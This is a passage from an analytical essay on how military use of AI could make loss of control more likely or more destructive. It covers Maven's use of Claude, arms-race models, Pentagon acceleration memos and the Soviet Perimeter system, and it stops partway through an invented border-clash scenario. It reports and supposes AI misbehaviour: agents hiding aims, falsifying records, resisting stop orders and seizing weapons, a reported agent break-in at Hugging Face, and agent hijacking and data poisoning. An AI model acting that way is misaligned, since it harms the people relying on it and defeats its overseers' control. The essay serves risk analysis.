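China has similar ambitions, but there is less public evidence of what its forces use. In 2020 it officially made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, part of Xi Jinping's plan to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study-group report from the Belfer Center, a policy of "military-civil fusion" connects the civilian AI industry to the armed forces, and laws require Chinese companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request.

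The report also describes researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. This is evidence of research and planning, but it does not establish which systems Chinese units have in service or whether a person must approve each attack. Outsiders learned much of what they know about American, Russian and Ukrainian systems from their use in wars, and China has not fought a recent war that would reveal its own.

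### Weapon software and frontier models

The arguments that an AI system might hide its aims, copy itself or resist shutdown concern frontier models and the agents that run on them. They hardly apply to the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, which may be able to recognise a propane tank, or to the vision models that draw boxes around vehicles in Maven. Nothing suggests that either could deceive its operators or copy itself to another machine.

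Military software can malfunction, act too quickly or make people dependent on it, whether or not it has goals of its own. For example, people could gradually hand over decisions to targeting software that has no such goals.

Maven also uses a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, but accounts differ on what Claude does there. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One says that Claude does not recommend targets directly, and describes it as an add-on that makes Maven's other parts easier to use. These accounts may be compatible, because the Post's description covers the whole of Maven.

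Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, says that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. CSIS also cites an unnamed official who credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

In Maven, Claude is therefore more like the supply agent at the bridge than the drone in Zaporizhzhia. These accounts do not describe it firing weapons, but it can influence what officers see and which options they consider. If it misled them, they might order the wrong attack while believing the decision was their own.

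Claude has proved hard for the Pentagon to replace. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon told its suppliers to stop using Claude in their work for it. Emil Michael, who heads the Pentagon's research and engineering, said he couldn't easily switch to other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

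## Why might military use make loss of control more likely?

A frontier model could answer a shop's customers in the morning and help to plan air strikes in the afternoon. It would be the same model, but the chance of people losing control of it could be very different. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues pick out three features of a deployment that affect the risk:

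- Criticality is how important the systems are that the AI interacts with, such as power grids or financial networks.
- Access is what the AI can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or other software.
- Permissions are the actions it may take without asking.

An AI needs both access and permissions to do its task. For example, an agent may be able to open a database of orders but lack permission to change it.

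In June 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) launched a planning tool called Agent Network. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). The table compares such an agent with a shop's refund chatbot. The scores, from 1 to 5, are rough judgements.

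| Feature | Customer-service chatbot | Military planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | 1: a mistake costs someone a little money | 5: a mistake could send forces to attack the wrong place |
| Access | 2: order records and a chat window | 4: intelligence, operational data and the plans commanders read |
| Permissions | 2: it may refund small sums | 1 if it only offers options, 4 if it can send orders to units |

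An agent that only offers options has fewer permissions than the chatbot. But if an officer has only two minutes to check each option, the agent's advice may have nearly the same effect as an order. Stix and colleagues also expect that even organisations that start carefully will widen a system's permissions over time, because restricting it makes it less useful and rivals may not restrict theirs.

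Stix and colleagues point out that high criticality mainly makes a malfunction more harmful, not necessarily more likely, although complexity and short reaction times can help a small fault to spread. They contrast an AI system that transliterates old documents in a military archive with one that helps to choose targets. Both are military uses, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes setting. The claim that military use makes loss of control more likely therefore needs further reasons to think that armed forces would deploy worse systems, give them more freedom or make them more likely to misbehave.

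### A race that rewards skimping

Rivalry can push both sides into risks that neither wants. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show this with a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage, so the teams could be armies that are each trying to be first to automate their command. It has five variables:

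- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
- μ sets how much capability matters. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

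The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

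s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

Suppose two armies are as hostile as the model allows (n = 2, e = 1) and μ is 1.5. If both start with complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. An army that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, a gain of about 0.0067. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so both armies cut safety. They stop at a safety level of 0.75, where the gain no longer exceeds the loss because winning with a less safe system is worth less. Each army still wins half the time, but there is now a 25% chance of disaster.

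The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less hostility between teams lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

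Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely in the model when teams know more about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. The safest column, where teams know least, is also the least realistic, since intelligence services exist to find out how far rivals have got. But Armstrong and colleagues don't simply recommend secrecy, because it can hinder the trust that agreements need. Their model also doesn't cover what would happen if rivals could check each other's precautions.

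*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster would hurt every team equally. That would be true of human extinction, but a faulty planning agent might mostly hurt the army that used it. Its enemy would then have less to fear from coming second, and less reason to skimp on safety. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, as some wartime leaders may.

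*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, in which the winner's advantage is so large that waiting loses its value. Rivals therefore deploy early, even if doing so risks a catastrophe that would harm them all, and however severe that catastrophe would be.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that states are in this position. It argues that racing carries serious risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If so, racing is against a state's own interests. But a government that believes it is in a race may cut back on safety even if that belief is wrong.

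### Haste before and during a war

The US government appears to believe it must move quickly on military AI, even if alignment is imperfect. The Department of War issued three memoranda on AI and related matters on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

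He may have used "alignment" to mean agreement between offices rather than in the AI researchers' sense, since his previous sentence was about cycle times and adoption rates. Either way, he was asking for more speed and somewhat less care.

Project leaders had to report progress monthly and give their first demonstrations by July, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth also said the department now regarded barriers in areas such as testing and evaluation as "operational risks". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* includes the objection that this approach measures success by how fast new technology spreads instead of how reliable it is.

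Some of these barriers may be paperwork that protects nobody. But if managers have to report on deployment speed, a month of testing counts against them immediately, while the fault it would have caught may not appear until they have changed jobs.

This happened about seven weeks before the US campaign against Iran began. War adds a more immediate pressure, because a commander may have to weigh the risk of using an untested system against the risk of losing soldiers that night. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. That would give commanders another reason to rely on software.

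Hasty deployment is more dangerous if the models are not ready. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested language models on 136 military scenarios, concluded in March that frontier models were not ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised. It also found catastrophic failures in models compressed by storing each weight in only four bits. An army in a hurry to run a model on a small computer in a vehicle could have good reason to compress it this way. Models have improved since March, so the conclusion about frontier models may be out of date for the best of them.

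### Secrecy

Armed forces have to keep secrets from their enemies, but secrecy also stops outsiders from finding faults that military staff missed. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) looked at loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. They found that governments and manufacturers were often vague about what the targeting software could do and whether anyone had used its autonomous modes in combat. They also complained that "human in the loop" was coming to describe a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

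Researchers without access to military systems can test commercial models on military questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to check whether models follow military doctrine, including rules that protect civilians. Its developers acknowledge that it doesn't measure long-term planning, coordination over many steps, enemy deception or disrupted communications. A planning agent could have to handle all of these early in a war, so a high score would mostly show that the model knew the rules.

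Official testers have more access, but AI agents are still difficult to test. The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* warns that both established and newer test methods rely on assumptions about behaviour that hold less well for AI agents because of how they are designed. For example, a tester can launch the same type of missile repeatedly under similar conditions and expect similar results, but an agent that chooses its own steps might do something different every time.

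Secrecy could also stop people from learning from failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and let METR investigate. If a military agent falsified its records in the same way, its operators might classify the incident, and other users of the same model would not learn about the fault.

Secret networks do have one advantage for control, since a system on a network with no internet connection has fewer places to copy itself to.

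### An enemy who chooses the inputs

A military planning agent may read intercepted messages, captured documents and pictures of a battlefield, all of which an enemy can influence. A shop's chatbot, by contrast, mostly reads messages from people who want help.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI. One is agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads and the agent follows them instead of its operator's. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. Stix and colleagues quote the US government's AI Action Plan, which acknowledges that AI systems remain vulnerable to such attacks. Developers can train models on hostile examples, but Bengio and colleagues report that no technique can yet make AI reliable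 enough for critical uses.

An enemy who just wants to cause confusion doesn't need to keep control of an agent. False instructions could set the agent on a course that neither side intended and neither can stop. If the enemy instead takes over the agent and directs it, somebody still controls it, so this would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

An enemy can also make loss of control more likely by jamming communications, even without tampering with the software. Jamming gives armed forces a reason to build weapons that nobody can call back, like the drones without antennas at Zaporizhzhia.

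### Training an AI to fight

Developers of civilian chatbots generally try to stop them from deceiving or harming people, but a military agent might have to plan ambushes, mislead enemy commanders and keep working when someone tries to stop it. An army might therefore train it to deceive, predict what other people believe and pursue plans despite obstacles, which Bengio and colleagues list among the abilities that could help a system escape control.

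These abilities endanger the army itself only if the agent uses them against its own side. That could happen through goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual location instead of to the coin. If only enemies get in an agent's way during training, it earns the same reward whether it learns to overcome the enemy or anyone who gets in its way. The army might not discover which the agent had learned until a commander tried to call off an attack.

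Trainers could include exercises in which the agent's own commander orders it to stop. But an enemy could fake such an order, so the army would also want the agent to ignore some orders to stop. Secure codes would help it tell real orders from fake ones, as long as the codes still worked during a battle and the agent had learned to obey real orders even when stopping meant failing its mission.

The evidence that training for combat would have this effect is indirect. OpenAI had trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face to be persistent, but the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could make them far less likely to break into infrastructure. This suggests that behaviour depends heavily on the setting and instructions, and a military agent would often be instructed to attack.

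### Do smaller wars add to the danger?

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving armed groups. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. They suggest three ways such wars could make loss of control more likely or more harmful.

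One reason is that a government losing territory every week may deploy a capable AI system before anyone has aligned it properly. This depends on safeguards delaying deployment or making the system less capable, and on leaders fearing defeat more than they fear a misaligned system.

Wars can also lead governments to give AI wider access and more permissions. A long war leaves a fragile state with fewer officials and officers, and AI could take over some of their work in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. Few people may then be left to supervise it. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that AI could have the opposite effect if it supports officials instead of replacing them, for instance by improving their records.

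Finally, military use could make loss of control harder to detect. Outsiders may not know what is happening in a war zone, or may be unable to tell whether a rogue AI caused it. Even if they can, perhaps no one will have the authority or safe access to shut the system down. Systems from several countries could also interact in ways that cause failures, even if none of them is misaligned. However, satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public information could make war zones easier to monitor.

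Kempkey and colleagues also argue that smaller wars raise the risks of great-power war and catastrophic terrorism. They call the claim about loss of control the most speculative of the three and a priority for further research. They don't put numbers on it because they would look more precise than the evidence allows. They are also unsure whether smaller wars would create more pressure to deploy AI than ordinary competition would anyway.

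All three pathways require small states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to be dangerous, perhaps because a developer has released its weights. The overall risk depends heavily on how many of them do. If all 61 wars involved such a system, and each had an independent 1% chance (a figure invented for illustration) of a serious loss of control in a year, the chance of at least one would be 46%. If only six wars did, it would be 6%.

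### The case for military caution

Armed forces also have reasons to be more careful with AI than most organisations. They depend on people and weapons following orders, and a system that might not is a liability in battle. Officers may be reluctant to hand their authority to software. Kempkey and colleagues accept that war could make leaders warier of unpredictable systems, because a failure could be militarily or politically disastrous.

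The Pentagon has shown some signs of this caution. It paused a contract after its drone boats collided. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has said the department historically made too little use of AI. That underuse could reflect caution, but it could also reflect slowness in buying software.

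If unreliable systems lose battles, skimping on safety brings little advantage, which the race model represents as a higher μ. For the two most hostile armies, raising μ from 1.5 to 2 removes the risk if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. But it only reduces the risk to 33% if each knows its own capabilities, and to 42% if both know everything.

Military caution works best against faults that appear in tests. A misaligned agent that hid its aims might pass every test and earn the trust of a commander who values reliability. Valuing obedience also offers little protection against people gradually handing decisions to software, because the software may be perfectly obedient. Much of the argument that military caution reduces the risk relies on slow testing, which Hegseth's policy aims to speed up.

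Better evidence could show whether caution or haste has more influence. Kempkey and colleagues want to know whether alignment makes these systems less capable in practice. An army could test this by running the same exercise with a tightly restricted agent and a less restricted one. If both produced equally good plans in the same time, haste would be no reason to remove the restrictions.

Records of permissions and tests would show how commanders act under pressure. The records would suggest haste if commanders had waived tests or widened agents' permissions once the fighting with Iran began, and caution if they had held back a system that failed a test even though a rival already had something similar.

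The most direct evidence would be a comparison of the same model's rate of control failures per hour in military and civilian use. Most of these failures would be small, and a low rate would not rule out a rare, serious one. Armed forces hold nearly all the records of failures in military use, so for now outsiders have to rely mostly on memos, speeches and announcements.

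## Why might military use make loss of control more destructive and harder to undo?

A common objection to worries about loss of control is that people could always walk into the data centre and switch the AI system off, because software can't guard a door or shoot anyone. That was true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They took over servers but couldn't stop a technician from unplugging them.

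One reply is that an AI system could get people to use force on its behalf. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with only a few hundred Spaniards and exploited a civil war to take over the empire. The essay argues that a superintelligent system with few resources of its own could steer human institutions in a similar way. But Pizarro's men already had bodies and weapons, and the objection is that software has neither.

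Control of automated forces could let an AI do more damage and resist being shut down. If the supply agent at the bridge can only write reports, it can do harm only through officers who believe them. If it also gains control of the armed drones that escort the convoys, it could use them against the technician who comes to unplug it.

### People who could refuse an order

Soldiers can refuse an order, or stall until someone cancels it. Suppose an order to shell the town next to the bridge has to pass through n people, and each would refuse with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the shelling goes ahead is

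P = (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of refusing an order, the chance that none of them refuses is about 11%. If machines that never refuse replace seven of the ten, that chance rises to 51%.

Real refusals are not independent, because one officer's refusal may encourage the next, or all ten may fear the same general. Soldiers have also carried out many terrible orders. An army could program its weapons to reject certain targets, such as hospitals, and a machine would not break that rule out of anger or panic. But the rule would protect the town only as long as neither a rogue AI system nor a reckless general could change the software.

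Weapons designers have long treated the number of people involved in using a weapon as a safety question. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that the engineers behind the Soviet nuclear command system studied how many people should take part in a decision to launch. They aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

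### Weapons that work without contact

An enemy will try to cut the links between commanders and their weapons, so designers must decide what a weapon should do when it loses contact.

| What the weapon does when it loses contact | If the enemy is jamming the link | If its own side wants to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | It is useless | Cutting the link is enough |
| Carries on | It keeps fighting | An order to stop has to reach it |

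An army that expects jamming every day but almost never expects a weapon to go rogue will probably want its weapons to keep operating when jamming cuts off communication. Secure codes for stop orders don't help if jamming blocks the orders.

Networks of weapons could be even harder to stop. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez describes swarms whose communications networks repair themselves, and minefields that do the same. A network that can bypass a relay the enemy has destroyed could probably also bypass one its owner has switched off.

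Physical weapons can't copy themselves. A small drone that ignores a recall is dangerous only until its battery runs out, although a mine may stay dangerous for years. Dubber and Lazar (2025) are more worried about military cyber agents, which plan and carry out hacking operations from start to finish. According to MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, they argue that such agents could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because they can copy themselves, spread their computing across many machines and back up their data. If an army built an agent to survive enemy attempts to delete it, the army might not be able to delete it either.

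### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed its leaders or cut them off. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a test on 13 November 1984, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The general staff sent a radio station near Moscow a "fail deadly" message that contained part of the launch codes and allowed the station to act on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a communications rocket, which took off and relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan. The missile took off forty minutes after the rocket.

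According to Blair, in a real attack the station would have responded if it lost contact with the general staff and there were nuclear explosions nearby. The rockets would have flown over every Soviet missile field, and the missiles would have fired without help from local crews. The station needed only a small team on site to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

Experts disagree about whether that team had any choice. For years many of them described Perimeter as entirely automatic, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though he says it is unknown how much autonomy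 the operators had. The documents seem to be better evidence than interviews of what Soviet leaders approved, although the surviving record is incomplete.

Even in Podvig's account, losing contact with the leadership was one of the conditions for a launch, so cutting communications to prevent a launch might have helped cause one. Perimeter therefore shows that a state will build a weapon that is very hard to stop by cutting it off from its commanders.

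It is weaker evidence that states will let machines decide, since Soviet leaders considered that option and rejected it. They also kept the missiles physically unable to launch in peacetime. Leaders first had to issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch possible and authorised a reserve command post to order one under certain conditions. One benefit, as the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) points out, was that leaders who could issue this command did not have to rush into a decision to fire when a warning came in.

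### Defences that a state cannot switch off

A state could also lose control of its forces by handing decisions to AI one at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that people could cede authority to AI through many small, convenient steps, as in the firms described earlier. Armies are under similar pressure, and the consequences of being slow may be far worse for an army than for a firm. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves consider AI-enabled weapons, and the careful integration of AI into command and control, increasingly essential for military strength.

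For example, an air-defence headquarters might first let software sort its radar reports, and then let it assign an interceptor to each incoming missile. Eventually the software might fire unless an officer objects, because the missiles arrive too quickly for an officer to approve each launch. Nobody would have decided to give up authority over air defence, but after some years the officers who knew how to run it without the software may have retired.

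Suppose engineers then find signs that the software is hiding faults. In peacetime they could switch it off for a week to investigate, but in wartime the enemy could attack while it was off. In the earlier example, a shutdown that cost $100 billion was worthwhile if the chance of $1 trillion in damage was above 10%. If the shutdown would also let through attacks that caused $400 billion in damage, the threshold would rise to 50%. A government that considered only these costs would then keep using a system even if it thought the system had a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe.

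Older weapons could fill the gap if the government had kept them working. A ceasefire would also help, but asking for one might reveal that its defences were about to go down.

Kempkey and colleagues suggest that leaders who expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage may deploy it early in ways that are hard to reverse. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that such advantages last. He reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. If military leads are equally short, gaining one is not worth ceding authority that is hard to take back. Leaders may disagree if they think a few months' lead could win the war.

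### Many weapons on one network

Suppose an army has 1,000 armed drones, and each has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault in any year. If the faults are independent, about ten drones go wrong each year, and a year with 30 would be extremely rare. Now suppose all 1,000 take their orders from one control system, which has the same 1% chance of a dangerous fault. In most years no drones go wrong, but about once a century all 1,000 do. The average is still ten a year, but an army that could cope with ten faulty drones might be unable to stop 1,000.

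The same network would also let a rogue AI system break into one control system instead of 1,000 drones. In Perimeter, a single order could reach every missile field and bypass the commanders in between.

Most military networks are far less unified than this. Armed forces use equipment of different ages from different suppliers, and much of it can't exchange data. A rogue system would therefore have to break into many networks separately, including some with no outside connection. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, also expected practical and organisational obstacles to slow many armed forces' adoption of AI over the following decade.

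This protection may not last, because armed forces are working hard to connect their systems, as the US has done with Maven. Although having no radio prevents a rogue AI system from taking over a drone, it also prevents the drone's commander from calling it back.

### Would an AI system seek weapons?

An AI system could gain control of weapons through a fault or because someone gave it permission. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that an advanced system would also have a reason to seek weapons. If its goals extend to the whole Earth, they will conflict with the goals of others, including its creators, governments, competing research teams and other AI systems. It would therefore pursue military power as an instrumental goal, whether it ultimately wanted to make paperclips or to protect humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation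 as creating the means to kill opponents or change their will without negotiating, so it includes hacking and blackmail.

They expect the danger to be greatest when the system is only slightly stronger than its rivals. They estimate that if 1,000 teams reached advanced AI at random times within a year, the first would lead by about eight hours. They admit that this is an extreme case, because most AI teams are not working on general systems. But a system with so short a lead might choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war, because it would have no time to find better ones. Any autonomous weapons it had created could go on fighting even if it then crashed or was switched off.

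Turchin and Denkenberger's argument relies heavily on the system having goals with no limits. They accept that a system that did not seek world domination would probably have little effect on world events. That seems to understate the danger, since a supply agent that only wanted to hide shortages could still cripple an army. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect rivalry to lead to an arms race, but Tarsney's results suggest that strong rivals weaken the motive to seek power. If so, a cautious system might leave its rivals alone instead.

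Building an army would also be very conspicuous. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks an AI system would be more likely to seize existing nuclear weapons or make very small, sophisticated ones. If he is right about seizing weapons, the forces that states automate matter more than anything an AI system might build.

### Fuel, repairs and rival forces

Automated weapons still depend on people for fuel, ammunition and repairs. Suppose 10,000 armed drones escape human control, and each day 5% of those remaining break down, run out of ammunition or are destroyed by enemy fire. Without new supplies, about half would be out of action in two weeks, and about 100 would be left after 90 days.

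A shortage of supplies would limit how long the drones could fight, but all 10,000 could attack on the first day. A nuclear missile needs no supplies after launch. People might also supply a rogue force by mistake. If the supply agent's orders looked normal, drivers would keep delivering fuel, especially in wartime, when stopping the trucks could get soldiers killed.

Other armed forces could destroy the rogue weapons, perhaps with automated weapons of their own. This is a strong reason to doubt that one captured army could conquer the world. But a foreign government might mistake rogue drones crossing its border for a deliberate attack by the country that owns them, and attack that country instead of helping it regain control.

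### Catastrophe without extinction

In 2025 Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined whether and how AI could kill every human, but not whether it would try.

A RAND report considers three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately include AI in nuclear decisions, AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or AI might take control without permission when safeguards were weak. The report concludes that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

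In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer considers what would happen if an AI system fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the world's nine nuclear states. People would be too numerous and too widely scattered for it to target everyone. The explosions would throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there would be too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

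The team could not rule out extinction through an engineered pandemic. It also found that deliberate and extreme heating of the climate could be an extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would help to cause such heating. In each case, an AI system would need to aim at extinction, control key physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and keep running without people to maintain it. Automated forces would make it easier for the AI to control physical systems. They would do much less to keep it running, because the power stations and data centres it depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died.

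Human extinction, the standard RAND uses, is very demanding. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least one million people across several regions of the world within a few years. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions without causing extinction, and regaining control of the AI system afterwards would not undo the damage. According to the RAND report, the survivors of a collapse would also be much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

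Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons alone will cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because making enough of them would be expensive and difficult. If one drone in five killed somebody, it would take five million drones to kill a million people. They see considerably more danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states won't let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because an enemy could manipulate the information the AI received and developers have no data from real nuclear wars to train it on. These are good reasons to leave the decision to a human, but doing so offers less protection if an AI system misleads that person.

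### A small group with obedient machines

People could also misuse automated forces that remain entirely under human control. Carayannis and Draper distinguish between a state that uses a superintelligent system to fight for global domination and a system that fights for domination on its own behalf. Similarly, within a country, a rogue AI system might seize the army's weapons, or a few generals might use automated weapons they control to arrest the government.

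A coup normally requires many people to cooperate or at least stay out of the way. Suppose the plotters need 1,000 soldiers and police officers, each of whom has a 1% chance of exposing the plot. If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If machines replace 950 of them, that chance rises to 61%. A plot is easier to hide when it involves fewer people, though these figures exaggerate the difference because real coups can survive a few refusals.

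A coup of this kind is not loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because somebody is directing the machines. Preventing one also requires different precautions. Aligning weapons with their operators' wishes would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would help the generals carry out a coup, and an off switch would not protect the public if the generals controlled it.

Developers could instead train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but a system that judges which orders to obey might wrongly refuse an order to stop. Requiring several independent offices to approve any large use of force at home could help against both dangers, since neither a general nor a rogue system with one officer's password could then give the order alone.

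A military that used AI to gain power could also lose control of the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger think that an AI system would find it hard to rebel early, because it would have to escape its creators and improve itself at the same time. A system that helped its owners gain power would have their protection, and Turchin and Denkenberger think those owners would most likely be military. If generals took power this way and then relied on the system to run the country, they would already have removed the courts, officials and rival commanders who might have helped them regain control of it.

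## Could automated forces escalate a war that no one chose?

Automated forces could widen a conflict even if nobody has seized them and every machine does what its owners told it to. In the fastest version, which writers on military AI call a flash war, two sides' systems would react to each other so quickly that they would be exchanging fire before any leader had decided to fight. Nobody has recorded a flash war, so the evidence comes from a financial crash, accidents with air-defence and early-warning systems, and games in which language models play national leaders.

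### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of their losses almost as quickly. Staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, investigated the crash and reported their results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they traced the trigger to one investor, who was selling 75,000 futures contracts to protect a holding of shares. The investor's program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

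Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, pointed out in *Crash Cart* that the contracts were worth over $4 billion. He saw no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. Once the program had shocked one market, other traders spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

Selling only 9% of the volume sounds cautious. But the program's own sales added to the volume, and so did the trades of other programs that bought the contracts and quickly sold them on. Suppose that ordinary trading comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k more times within the minute. The volume V in minute t is then

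V(t) = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V(t − 1)

The volume settles about 10% above B if nobody resells the contracts, and at more than double B if each contract changes hands five more times. If k is above about 10, the volume keeps growing, and the program sells faster and faster because of trading that it caused, even though every program is following its rule.

Two armies could get into a similar loop. Suppose each side's software responds to an attack by doing as much damage as its side suffered, but its sensors overestimate that damage by 20%. Each full exchange then multiplies the damage by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so after ten exchanges it is 38 times its original level. Commanders on both sides would believe they had only matched the damage they suffered. If each side did 10% less damage than it suffered, the damage would fall to 12% of its original level after ten exchanges.

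The faster the two sides respond to each other, the further a conflict can escalate before anyone can step in. If ten exchanges happen at a rate of one a day, leaders have ten days to notice that something is wrong, but if they happen every 30 seconds, leaders have only five minutes.

### What markets have and wars lack

Armies have no equivalent of most of what limited the damage from the crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices.

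| In a market | In a war |
|---|---|
| An exchange can halt trading for everybody at once | Each side can stop only its own forces, and may fear being attacked if it stops first |
| Regulators can require records from every trader | No referee stands above both sides, and each side hides what it knows |
| Exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can cancel a death |
| A trader who is losing money can leave | A state under attack cannot leave |

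Secrecy also makes the loop harder to find in advance. An army can test its software against a guess at the enemy's, but the two real systems may first interact in a crisis.

In other ways, the comparison overstates the speed of war. A program can sell a contract in a fraction of a second, but a missile may take minutes to arrive and a column of tanks takes hours. Forces also run out of ammunition and reachable targets. A flash war is therefore most plausible where machines already react in seconds, as in air defence, jamming and cyberattacks.

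### An invented border clash

Suppose the river under the bridge is the border between two states at peace, West and East, and both have automated part of their defences. West's software jams any drone that crosses the river and shoots it down if it keeps coming. If a weapon hits West's forces, the software fires at whoever controls that weapon. East's software sends armed drones to look for any patrol drone it loses, and these armed drones are allowed to destroy a radar that locks on to them. Lawyers on each side have approved that side's rules as self-defence.

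| Minutes and seconds | Who or what acts | What happens |
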